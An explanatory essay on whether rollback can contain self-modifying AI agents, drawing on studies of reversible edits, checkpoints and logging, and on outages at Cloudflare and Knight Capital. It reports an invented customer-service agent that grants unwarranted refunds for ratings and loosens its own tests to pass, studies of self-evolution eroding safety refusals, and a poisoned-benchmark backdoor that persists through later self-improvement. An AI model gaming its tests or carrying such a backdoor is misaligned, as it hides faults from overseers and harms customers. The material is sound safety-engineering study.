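# Whether rollback can contain a self-modifying agent that changes its world and its evaluators

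## What rollback does and what it takes for granted

Rollback means replacing a software system, or part of it, with an earlier version after a change has turned out badly. Software engineers use it routinely. According to Google's *Introduction* to its book on running large services, changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages, and the company responds by releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and rolling back safely. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, says that when Google's engineers find or suspect an error in a new release, they roll it back before investigating. Hilton advises against releasing a quick patch instead, because people coding under pressure make mistakes and each hasty patch takes the service further from a version known to work.

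Engineers now also apply rollback to AI agents that change themselves. Such an agent can rewrite its own instructions, spend money or send messages while the bad version is running, and alter the tests that should have caught the problem. This makes it much less obvious that returning to an earlier version contains the fault. Containment means keeping the harm from a bad change within a known limit and stopping it from recurring, which takes more than getting the old software running again.

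### Agents that change themselves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a payment system, and reading the results. An agent is self-modifying if its own operation makes lasting changes to it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, call such systems self-evolving. They require that the agent's own observations, actions or feedback update some stored state that shapes its later behaviour, so an agent that only looks things up in a fixed library does not qualify. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent modifies itself if it adds "run the tests first" to its standing instructions, but not if it only reminds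 itself once, for the current patch.

Published lists of the changeable parts differ in how finely they cut. For rollback a fine cut is useful, since each part may need its own saved copy:

- the weights, which are the numbers inside the language model that training sets;
- the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task;
- the tools, meaning the functions the agent can call and the descriptions that explain how to call them;
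- the skills, procedures that the agent wrote down after one task and can reuse in another;
- the memory, which holds notes and records of past work;
- the harness, the software around the model that supplies all of these and sets the rules for acting;
- the tests that judge the agent, where the agent can write to them.

The harness's state is easy to underestimate. In *EvoUndo*, a study of agents that alter their own harness while running, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) include in that state the rules that route requests, the order of the filters each request passes through, temporary files and open network connections.

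A change can also be harmful without altering the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent summarise strategies from its past work over three rounds, then gave it those summaries as context. Its refusal rate on a benchmark of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The model's weights had not changed, so restoring a saved copy of them would not have reversed the drop.

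Pu and colleagues divide self-modification into four steps: the system diagnoses a weakness, proposes a revision, evaluates the proposal and installs it if it passes. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, give an example from a platform that repairs its own agents. Records of past conversations show an airline agent cancelling bookings without asking the customer. The platform adds "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's prompt, a second language model approves the edit, and the new prompt goes live with no human author.

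That second model is an evaluator. The term covers whatever judges the agent and so decides whether a change is kept: a test suite, a metric such as the average customer rating, a judge model or a person. An evaluator can both admit changes and flag the problems that lead someone to reverse them.

### Checkpoints and canary releases

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some part of the agent, kept so that the operator can restore it. The copy has to contain enough information to undo the agent's changes. Sah and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes the time it waits for a reply from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the system contains only the new value, so an undo needs a separate record of the old one. It also needs a record that the setting existed before the change, because if the agent had created it, the right undo would be to delete it.

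The list is longer for a whole agent. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a complete recovery package includes the prior configuration, the versions of tools and interfaces, the routing state, information on whether the old version can read the current memory format, and any steps needed to convert data back. The paper also treats rollback as a procedure to test in advance, as does Hilton, who advises rolling back every few weeks for practice.

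Designers disagree about how much to restore at once. *Exo* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own running code, with separate rollback for the code, the agent's stored state and the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. *AgentRewind* (2026) instead restores the agent's working context and its environment together. Separate restoration is more flexible, but it can leave old code running with newer memory. Hilton describes the same hazard in conventional software, where engineers undo a faulty release that changed a database's layout and return to a program that nobody has tested with the new layout. Hilton's remedy is to release an intermediate version first, identical to the old one except that it can handle both layouts. An agent that reorganises its own memory will not usually have taken that precaution.

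A canary release limits how many users a bad version reaches before the operator rolls it back. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the practice as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. A small share of users gets the new version, and the rest stay on the old one as a comparison group. If the two groups' error rates differ too much, the operator pauses the release and rolls it back. Google gives the example of a version that fails 20% of requests, which would produce a 20% overall error rate if released to everyone but 1% if released to 5% of traffic.

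### Three meanings of "undoing"

Undoing a change can mean restoring the system's earlier behavior, repairing what the bad version did, or preventing the same thing from happening again. A single rollback can do only the first of these.

Restoring the old behaviour is the narrowest of the three and the easiest to measure. Wang and Qi define restoration fidelity as the share of a fixed set of test tasks on which the agent gets the same outcome after the undo as it did before the change. Because the agent's results vary a little from run to run, they compare this score with what two runs of an unchanged agent would give.

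Repair deals with what happened while the bad version was live. Wang and Qi measure this with the blast radius, the share of test tasks whose outcome differed while the change was in place. The blast radius is a lower bound because it covers only the test tasks. The operator has to track real side effects, such as an issued refund, at the point where the agent calls its tools. On Wang and Qi's platform, an operator can reverse a change to the prompt, the tool definitions or the skills by writing back the old value, and a change to the weights by switching back to the earlier ones. Neither operation changes the blast radius, because neither can take back an answer that a user has read or a call that the agent has made.

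Repair therefore needs compensation, a new action that makes up for an earlier one, such as sending a correction to everyone who received a wrong answer. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which presents a method for tracing and repairing the consequences of bad memories, also uses "rollback" only for restoring the agent's memory and its record of what it did, which cannot undo irreversible effects outside the agent.

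Preventing a recurrence is a separate task, and a perfect restore can make this harder. The restored agent is in the same condition as before it made the bad change, with no record of the result, so similar experience may well lead it to make that change again. *Exo* and *AgentRewind* both partly address this by keeping a record of earlier attempts that survives the restore. Chen and colleagues distinguish between blocking a harmful event, repairing the stored item that caused it, and repairing everything the agent derived from that item. They found little research that checks whether a fault returns once the agent resumes changing itself. In conventional engineering, people do this work. Google's teams write up each significant incident, look for all of its root causes and assign someone to correct them.

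In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. That count combines three operations: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing a committed outside effect such as a payment. They judge the last to be the rarest and most important. Their categories do not include preventing a recurrence.

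### The case for rollback as containment

There is a good argument for relying on rollback, which is that it limits the harm a bad version can do. Suppose a service handles *N* conversations a day, a new version receives a share *c* of them and does harm in a fraction *f* of those, and the operator restores the old version after *T* days. The number of harmful conversations is then *c* × *f* × *N* × *T*, and it stops growing once the old version is restored. An operator who keeps *c* and *T* small can let an agent try many changes without predicting which will be bad, and can know in advance how much harm they could do.

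This conclusion follows only if six things are true.

1. The operator can restore every part that changed.
2. The operator can identify a version from before the fault.
3. The operator can reverse the effects outside the agent.
4. The data and the users are still those that the old version suited.
5. The evaluator still measures what it did before.
6. The fault shows while the new version has reached few people.

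The premises support different parts of the argument. The harm stops at day *T* only if the restore is complete (1), the restored version is clean (2), and that version is still good for the people and data it now encounters (4). The size of *T* depends on whether the evaluator still registers the fault (5). If it doesn't, neither *T* nor the harm has an upper limit. A small *c* helps only when the fault is visible in a small sample (6). The operator can cancel even a small amount of harm only where outside effects are reversible (3).

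Most of these premises hold for conventional software without extra effort. Programmers keep every version of the code with a date and an author, the program does not write its own tests, and a faulty web page seldom changes what its readers will want next week. There are exceptions, such as the altered database, but engineers can list them and plan around them. A self-modifying agent makes all six premises less likely to hold at once, often through the same few actions.

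Rollback keeps some of its value even when one of its premises is false. If the agent has paid out money that the company cannot recover, restoring the old version still prevents the next payment. The operator loses part of the guarantee, and how much depends on which premise has failed and how badly.

### A customer-service agent, reverted after five days

In an invented example, a company runs a customer-service agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day. The agent may edit its own prompt, memory and tests, and it may grant refunds. One day it refunds a customer who has no valid claim, and the customer leaves the highest rating. The agent writes a memory note that refunds produce good ratings, and later adds more notes like it. It then rewrites its prompt to offer a refund at the first sign of a complaint. The new version fails tests that require it to refuse a refund, so the agent loosens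 those tests until it passes. The new version goes to all customers at once. Five days and 50,000 conversations later, someone in finance notices the refund total, and the operator restores the version that was running before the first of these edits.

The opening of the story resembles an experiment in which Shao and colleagues simulated a service agent through 100 rounds of conversation and checked it on ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The story's edited tests and five-day delay were added for the example.

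| What the five days changed | Does the restore reach it? |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Yes |
| The memory notes | Yes, if the checkpoint includes the memory |
| The loosened tests | Only if the operator saved the tests as well |
| The refunds already paid | No |
| The answers that customers received | No |
| The conversation logs and ratings now in the company's records | No |
| What customers have come to expect when they complain | No |

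The agent didn't change its weights or tools, so rollback doesn't need to restore them. The rating system that rewarded the first refund is also unchanged.

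## Restoring the agent's own parts

The operator in the refund example could restore the old prompt because a copy existed. The first premise of the case for rollback is that the operator can do the same for every part the agent has changed. That premise is false if nobody kept the old version of some part. It can also fail when the copies exist but the operator restores only some of them, and the restored parts don't work with the ones left in place.

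### Saved copies and generated undos

An operator can restore a setting by writing back its old value if that value was saved. Otherwise, the operator needs a new change that cancels the bad one, usually written by a language model.

The second approach is harder because overwriting destroys information. In the earlier example, an edit raised a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, but it would also have changed a timeout of 20 seconds to 60. A procedure that uses only the current setting cannot restore the original value in both cases. More generally, if an edit *m* takes different starting states *s* and *s′* to the same result, so that *m*(*s*) = *m*(*s′*), no function of that result can return *s* in one case and *s′* in the other.

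Sah and colleagues therefore write the undo as a function of three inputs, *u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*), *R*). The first is the state after the edit. The second is the relevant old values, which the system records before the edit runs. The third is a receipt that the edit produces, because some of the information the undo needs does not exist before the edit runs. For example, if an edit opens a network connection, the system learns the connection's identifier only once it is open, and the undo needs that identifier to close the right one.

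A list of old values is still not enough to restore some parts. If an agent inserts a rate limiter at the front of the chain of filters that each request passes through, the undo has to remove it and restore the other filters' positions, because the order of the filters affects what happens to a request.

Model weights are the clearest case of lost information. Fine-tuning a model in place overwrites its weights, and the new weights contain no record of the old ones. Operators can avoid this by instead training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, and keeping the previous adapter.

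### How well each kind of undo restores behaviour

Wang and Qi compared the two kinds of undo in an experiment. They label each change with a number *g*, for re-approval. If the operator kept the old value, the undo is a plain write and *g* = 0. Otherwise *g* = 1, because someone has to generate the undo and get it approved by the same evaluator that approved the bad change. They also measured restoration fidelity (how much of the old behaviour returns) and blast radius (how many outcomes the live change altered).

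They used the 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to work on a database. An automated loop read transcripts of failures on 30 of the tasks, proposed a new system prompt and installed it if it scored better. They held back the other 20 for testing. The evaluator was the benchmark's own programmatic check, so a poor judge could not distort the comparison.

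Two runs of the unchanged agent had the same outcome on 95% of the held-out tasks, which set the noise floor. After Wang and Qi changed the prompt and then restored the saved copy, agreement with the original agent was again 95%. The difference was 0.000 (95% confidence interval −0.038 to 0.038). This result is expected because the restored prompt was identical to the original, and Wang and Qi present it as a control.

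They then hid the original prompt and asked the model that writes the revisions to produce an undo. It wrote three. With these installed, the agent matched its original outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, against a noise floor of 98% for those tasks. The average shortfall was about 16 percentage points, or roughly one task in six.

The size of that shortfall is less certain than its direction. Wang and Qi measured it on the 30 training tasks but tested the saved copy on the held-out ones. The three undos were also close rewrites of one another, which makes them more like one example than three. All three failed the approval check, so the loop would not have installed any of them. They solved 52% to 57% of the training tasks, compared with 62% for the original prompt, a gap small enough to be chance. On a live platform, that failure would leave the bad version in place until a person stepped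 in.

Wang and Qi also measured what happened while a change was live. They ran three approved prompt edits, one at a time, on all 50 tasks. Of the 150 outcomes, 38 differed from the original agent's, which came to 17% of tasks after subtracting noise. Twenty of the 38 went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average pass rate barely moved, and an operator watching only the average would have noticed almost nothing. Because nearly half of the changed outcomes were improvements, the 17% is a poor measure of how much harm the edits did.

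### A rule for changes that no person approves

Wang and Qi derive a rule from these measurements. A change may go live without human sign-off only if *g* = 0 and the evaluator's strength, σ, is at least some minimum. They define σ as the Matthews correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for an evaluator that always returns the same verdict. If nobody has measured σ, the platform refuses the change and records why. Wang and Qi had reason to require measurement because they had found that one of their own approval gates gave the same score whatever the balance of the data it was judging.

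They require both conditions because neither can replace the other. Even a strong evaluator sometimes approves a bad change, and without a saved copy that mistake is permanent. Saved copies don't make a useless evaluator safe, because the agent would keep replacing one arbitrary version with another.

On their platform, the rule lets edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills go live unattended but requires a person for weight updates because of how those updates are evaluated. The platform keeps the previous adapter, so *g* = 0, but it relies on a model judge to decide whether the new weights are better, and Wang and Qi do not trust that judge to work unsupervised.

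The rule is clear, but the evidence for it is limited. Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits, and their conclusions about tools, skills and weights follow from the definitions alone. They developed the rule on one platform and applied it retrospectively. They give no general value for the minimum σ. Weaker evaluators chose worse changes in the airline tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23), and a second set of tasks, about retail, showed no trend.

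They also exclude adversarial and misaligned agents, and consider only the ordinary mistake of approving a change that should have failed. This exclusion matters because *g* = 0 is useful only if the agent cannot reach the saved copy. An agent with write access to the store of old prompts could alter the backup along with the original, and the platform would still list the change as reversible.

Within those limits, the advice to keep the old version seems right. A prompt is a few pages of text, so saving every version takes almost no storage. Without a saved copy, a model would have to reconstruct text it can no longer access.

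### When the agent has to supply its own undo

A harness's prompts are easy to copy. It is less obvious what to save for its sequences, event listeners (functions that run when a particular event occurs), files and open connections. Sah and colleagues studied whether a model that edits its own harness can supply a working way to undo its edits.

They gave an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, 600 tasks that each called for an improvement to a simulated harness. For each task, the model wrote an edit, a procedure to record the old state and an undo procedure to restore it. The recovery test started the harness in many states, applied the edit, ran the undo and checked whether the harness had returned to its starting state. Testing many states matters because an undo that always sets the timeout to 30 seconds would pass if the only test case began at 30. To pass, an undo had to work in all ten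 states used for development, at least 19 of 20 hidden states of a similar kind, and at least 19 of 20 with an unfamiliar structure.

Of the 600 edits, 478 improved the harness's capability, but 197 of those (about two in five) failed the recovery test. A system that kept every edit that improved performance would have installed those 197 too, even though the procedures supplied with them could not undo them.

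The failure rate depended heavily on which part the agent edited. All 96 useful edits to configuration settings came with a working undo, but 47 of 85 useful edits to tools and 75 of 76 useful edits to the chain of filters failed the recovery test.

Sah and colleagues then tried to repair the failures. They left each edit unchanged and gave the model up to four attempts to fix the recording and recovery steps, with feedback from the test. The same method had repaired 114 of 120 undos that they had broken on purpose, when the feedback diagnosed the type of defect. None of the four styles of feedback repaired any of the 197 natural failures, while asking the model to start again without feedback repaired six.

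To find out why, they wrote a conventional program that constructs an undo from the edit and the starting state. The program succeeded on 48 of the 197 using only the undo operations that the model had been allowed, and on 143 more with a larger set. The original set could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing rules, but could not put an item back at its place in a sequence, unregister a listener, restore a file, close a connection, or combine several such steps in reverse order. The last six failed because of the program's own shortcomings.

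The two groups needed different help. In the group of 48, the model had the operations it needed, but its feedback named only the affected subsystem. When Sah and colleagues added the exact location of each wrong item, what was wrong with it and the order in which the edit had made its changes, the number repaired rose from 0 to 38. In the group of 143, no amount of detail helped until the model had the larger set of operations, with which it repaired 142.

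| Feedback and undo operations | Repaired, of the 48 | Repaired, of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| General feedback, original operations | 0 | 0 |
| Exact feedback, original operations | 38 | 0 |
| General feedback, larger set | 38 | 142 |
| Exact feedback, larger set | 34 | 133 |

Exact feedback slightly lowered success once the model had the larger set, though a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, did not show the same drop. The headline figure may also not hold for other models. Given the larger set and general feedback, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 18 of 48 failures from the harder group, while gpt-oss-120b repaired 47 of the same 48. Better operations made the repairs possible on both models, but the models differed greatly in how many they found.

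In these results, "recovered" means only that the simulated parts of the harness have returned to their starting state. The simulation leaves out third-party services and any process that the harness does not manage. The test also does not check for effects that appear during recovery and vanish before the final comparison.

Passing a small test is weaker evidence that an undo will work in other states. On 300 new tasks, 179 undos worked in two development states, but 30 of them failed the stricter test on 100 hidden states. When Sah and colleagues required success in 20 development states, all 105 undos that passed also passed the hidden test, but this requirement also rejected 47 undos that would have passed it. An operator who has tried an undo once, from the agent's current state, knows rather little about whether it will work next month.

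### Undoing one edit and keeping the later ones

By the time an operator finds a bad edit, the agent may have made several good ones since. Sah and colleagues tested this situation on the 300 new tasks by making one edit, then a second legitimate edit, and then trying to undo only the first.

The study compared three ways to restore the harness: a full snapshot, a targeted copy, and an undo written by the model. The snapshot restores the whole harness as it was before the first edit, while the targeted copy restores only the values that the first edit touched.

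| Method | Later edit to a different part | Later edit to the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Targeted copy | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Model-written undo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot scored zero because it also erased the second edit, which the test counted as failure. An operator willing to lose the later edits would get exactly the old harness back. The longer the delay, the more edits are lost. If the agent edits itself many times a day, restoring a snapshot from five days ago discards a lot of good work, and the operator may hesitate.

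Targeted copies avoided that problem when the two edits were independent, and the model-written undo never succeeded on a task where the targeted copy failed. This supports the same conclusion as Wang and Qi's experiment and covers a much wider range of parts. Sah and colleagues intend their method for cases where direct restoration is unavailable, but they have not shown that it works better in those cases.

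Neither selective method was dependable when both edits changed the same part, such as two filters added to one chain. In that case the targeted copy failed on 141 of 300 tasks. The test did not cover later edits that the agent derived from the bad one, and tracing those is a separate problem.

### Logging every edit

Targeted copies require the system to know in advance what to save. The alternative is to record everything. Ding and colleagues give the general reason to do this. A rollback depends on records made when the agent acted, and nobody can add missing records later.

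*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which takes this idea furthest. ActiveGraph treats an append-only log, one that allows additions but no changes, as the authoritative record, whereas in most agents the log is a by-product. Every tool call, model response, result and change of rules is an event in the log. The system computes the agent's current state by starting from nothing and applying the events in order, an operation called replay. To see the agent as it was before event 500, the operator replays the first 499.

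Language models make replay difficult because the same prompt can produce different answers. ActiveGraph therefore stores each response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full request. When replay reaches the same request, it uses the stored response instead of making a new call. In a demonstration that researches three companies for an investor, the log contained 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs from recorded responses produced identical logs.

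The operator can also fork a run, which means copying its history up to a chosen event and continuing differently from there. An operator who changes something at step 150 of a 200-step run does not have to rerun the first 149 steps.

Nakajima argues that this would suit self-modifying agents well. If the agent's rules are part of the logged state, a change to the rules is an event like any other. The operator can see when it happened and what triggered it, and can return to the point just before it. The agent could also try a proposed edit in a fork and compare the result with the original run before adopting it. Nakajima says that this is an implication of the design and that the paper does not build or test a self-improving agent.

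The argument is persuasive where it concerns information. A complete log contains the old value of everything it covers, so the problem of the overwritten timeout does not arise. In practice, the log might be less useful for several reasons.

Replay reproduces a past run from stored answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave the same way afterward. After the restore, the model answers new requests live. If the provider has changed the model in the meantime, the restored agent may act differently even though its log is perfect.

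A log also covers only what passes through it. ActiveGraph requires the agent's components to do all their outside work through the system's own tool and model functions, but it does not enforce this when they run. Violations show up later, when a strict replay fails to match the record. If an agent rewrote one of its own files by some other route, the log would omit a change that the operator needs a record of.

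Forking is also risky because the agent makes live calls after the fork point. A trial run of a proposed edit could send real messages or payments unless the operator replaces those tools with harmless stand-ins. Nakajima notes that any tool with outside effects still has them the first time it runs. Replay also gets slower as the log grows, and ActiveGraph cannot yet compress old history, which is a drawback for an agent meant to run for years.

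### Restoring some parts and not others

Wang and Qi could restore behaviour by restoring a prompt because nothing else in the agent had changed. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) proposes keeping a language model's memories and skills in separate versioned files, but explains that going back to an older set of files does not undo any training of the model. Getting the old behaviour back also requires the same weights, the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model) and the same settings for choosing each next word.

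Existing products restore less than a user might assume. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, saves a checkpoint before each user request and can restore the project's files, the conversation or both. It does not restore files that the agent changed through shell commands, or most changes made by subagents, the helper agents that it starts for parts of a task. It also deletes old file snapshots, by default after about 30 days. Anthropic documents these limits and tells users to keep a proper version history as well. If an agent stores its own instructions and skills as files, whether a checkpoint could undo an edit to them would depend on how the agent made the edit.

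Restoring the files without the conversation creates a mismatch between them. *AgentRewind* reports a comparison in which the system restored only the environment. The agent's working context still contained the abandoned actions and the conclusions drawn from them, which could interfere with later decisions. Telling the agent to disregard them is weaker than removing them. *ChronoMem* (2026), a version-control system for agent memory, treats such an instruction as only an approximation of rollback, because the model can still use the later memories.

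An operator sometimes wants to restore only part of an agent. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, in Claude Code and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the line. By the time of the release, users had been complaining of worse results for over a month because of two earlier changes to the harness. Engineers investigating the complaints removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the length limit lowered scores by 3%, so they removed it on 20 April and kept the new model.

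People made these changes, so the case is only an analogy for self-modification, but it shows what a good partial restore can require. The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like one vague decline. The engineers could remove a single line with some confidence because they had tested the model with and without it.

### Two outages

Two failures of conventional software show how much depends on the parts that an operator leaves alone.

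Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot. The model reads a file listing the features it uses. Cloudflare (2025) attributes its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions, which caused the query that builds this file to return duplicate rows. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 features, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it read the file.

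Restoring an earlier version of the file fixed the main problem, but copying it into place was not enough. The query ran every five minutes and sent its output to the whole network, so the next bad file would have replaced the good one. Engineers stopped the creation and distribution of new files at 14:24, put a known good file into the distribution queue and forced the routing software to restart. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06.

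Before finding the cause, the team had moved two services back to an older version of the routing software. This reduced the damage, but the fault remained because the older version read the same bad file. Instead of crashing, it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots would have turned away real people.

An agent may revise its prompt after each batch of conversations. If the operator restores the prompt but leaves the revision process running, the process may write the bad instruction again from the same memories, just as Cloudflare's query could produce another bad file every five minutes. The operator should therefore pause self-modification before restoring anything, and check what the process will read when it resumes.

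At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, going back to older code made things much worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the facts in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had a program, running on eight servers, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that checked whether a Power Peg order was complete, and did not test the function again. If anyone had switched Power Peg on, it would have kept sending orders after an order was complete.

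In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to each order. The flag had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new function. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. While trying to find the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg in the older code, so those servers began to fail as the eighth had. In about 45 minutes the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

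The order does not give the share of the loss caused by the attempted rollback, so the full amount should not be attributed to it. But it is clear why the rollback failed. Knight restored the old code on its servers, but the orders reaching them still used the flag with its new meaning. Cloudflare's old file worked because the software reading it still expected that kind of file, and because the engineers had stopped the process that would have replaced it.

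Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives an ordinary example of this sort of mismatch. Two servers each send a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and each closes the connection if the other's signal is late. Engineers then change the interval to ten seconds. Each version works when both servers run it, but an old server will close its connection to a new one because the signals arrive too late. Amazon's solution is the same as Hilton's, an intermediate version that can handle both forms. Engineers confirm that every server has this version before they switch on the new behaviour, a precaution that Knight lacked. They also wait several days between the two steps, because once the new behaviour is on, they can no longer safely return to the original version.

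A self-modifying agent could produce a mismatch like Knight's within its own harness. Suppose the customer-service agent changes its refund tool to take amounts in cents instead of dollars, and updates its prompt to match, so refunds are still correct. The operator later finds an unrelated fault in the tool and restores an exact copy of the old version, but leaves the new prompt in place. For a $25 refund, the agent now sends the number 2,500, and the old tool pays out $2,500.

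*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also lists feature flags, the switches that turn functions on and off, among the possible contents of a recovery package. Such a list helps, but it does not establish that the restored parts work together. An agent that has changed five parts, one after another, has run only six of the 32 possible combinations of old and new parts. An operator who restores whichever parts look suspicious may well create one of the other 26, which nobody has run.

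Amazon tests for this by installing a new version on about half the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then rolling back in the same stages, with realistic traffic throughout. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to run the test tasks on the exact mixture of parts that the restore will produce, before customers use it. Restoring everything from a single checkpoint avoids most of that testing, but the operator loses every good edit made since the checkpoint.

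## Tracing where a fault began and what was built on it

The second premise of the case for rollback is that at least one saved copy dates from before the fault and the operator can tell which one it is. If this is false, even a perfect restore brings back the fault.

### How long to keep checkpoints

Suppose an agent edits itself once a day and the operator keeps the latest 30 versions. The edit on day 1 introduces a fault that takes 45 days to show, so the operator learns of it on day 46. By then the operator has only the versions from day 17 to day 46, all of which contain the fault. The operator discarded the last clean version, from day 0, on day 30.

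The operator therefore has to keep versions for longer than the time a fault can stay hidden plus the time it takes to investigate. Nobody knows in advance how long that is. Claude Code keeps old file snapshots for about 30 days by default, which would also have been too short here.

For prompts, notes and skills, the simplest policy is to keep every version. But a copy of a large model's weights can take hundreds of gigabytes, so the operator may want to keep fewer of the older ones. Keeping daily copies for a week, weekly copies for eight weeks and monthly copies for a year means storing 27 copies, compared with 30 in the example. That schedule would have left a clean version at most a week older than the fault, so restoring it would lose up to a week of good edits from before the fault, as well as those made since.

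The operator also has to work out which versions are clean. With a test that reveals the fault, the quickest way is to test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change from good to bad, and so on. This takes about six rounds for 64 versions. It is less reliable for agents than for ordinary programs because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. A fault that appears in one run out of five will stay hidden through three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If a contaminated version passes the test this way, the search moves on to later versions and the operator ends up restoring one that has the fault. Chen and colleagues point out that an unsafe change can also lie dormant until a later task activates it, so a run without visible harm does not establish that a version is safe.

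A fault may have started before the edit that did the visible damage. In the refund example, most of the losses came from the rewritten prompt, but the agent wrote that prompt because of an earlier memory note. If an operator rolled back only to the day before the prompt changed, the note would remain, and the agent might well write the same prompt again.

### Thompson's compiler

A saved version can also look clean and still reproduce the fault. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson described how this could happen with a compiler, the program that turns human-written source code into the binary code a machine runs.

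Thompson's attack made two changes to the compiler. One made it insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The other made it insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of the compiler. An attacker could compile this altered source once, keep the resulting binary and then delete both changes from the source. The source would then show nothing wrong, but compiling it with that binary would produce another compiler containing both changes.

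Recovery requires a binary from before the attack, or a new one built without the contaminated compiler. Restoring an older copy of the source would not help, because the contaminated binary would still compile it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, Thompson actually carried out the attack on colleagues. A bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed and rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, which ended the attack.

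A self-modifying agent is like the compiler because its current version writes the next one. If the operator restores the agent's old tests and data but lets the contaminated version keep editing, that version may pass the fault to its successors.

One systematic way to check a suspect compiler is to build its source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same source again, and compare that binary with the suspect one bit for bit. The comparison works because a compiler can produce the same output every time. There is no direct equivalent for agents, because two uncontaminated runs of self-improvement will usually produce different agents.

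### Coding agents improved on a corrupted benchmark

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tried a version of Thompson's attack on three self-modifying coding agents from published research. Each agent takes a benchmark, studies its own results, changes its harness and tests the new version, while its language model stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) writes new tools for itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents mainly rewrite their own standing instructions.

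Roesner and Kohno gave the agents a benchmark whose tasks they could pass only by writing code with a particular security weakness. They then tested the resulting agents three times on each of ten neutral tasks that did not require the weakness. All 30 solutions were insecure in each of the three systems. Agents that had improved using a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure solutions.

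The attack succeeded on the DGM only after Roesner and Kohno altered its original prompt, which steers it away from changes that suit only one benchmark. Even then, two of the three models they tried in the DGM wrote safe code on the neutral tasks. Early trials with several other kinds of weakness failed.

To test whether the fault would disappear by itself, they let one contaminated agent from each system continue improving on different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure afterwards.

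| Benchmark for continued improvement | DGM, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrupted one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One designed with knowledge of the fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because the agents' insecure code still worked and passed, so they had no reason to change it. The general security benchmark included a task aimed at this weakness, but the task lacked the cues that triggered the insecure behavior. The DGM agent passed that task about half the time by not using its faulty tool, but it kept using the tool in ordinary work.

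The benchmark designed with knowledge of the fault worked much better, but only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA narrowed it to fewer situations. The DGM added a safe tool beside the faulty one but sometimes still used the faulty one. So although SICA's score of zero shows that its behaviour improved on those tasks, part of the fault remained in its instructions.

Roesner and Kohno tested continued improvement and did not restore a checkpoint. Their results give an operator strong reason to doubt that later good updates will undo an earlier bad one. Only a benchmark built around the fault made much difference, and an operator can build one only after identifying the fault.

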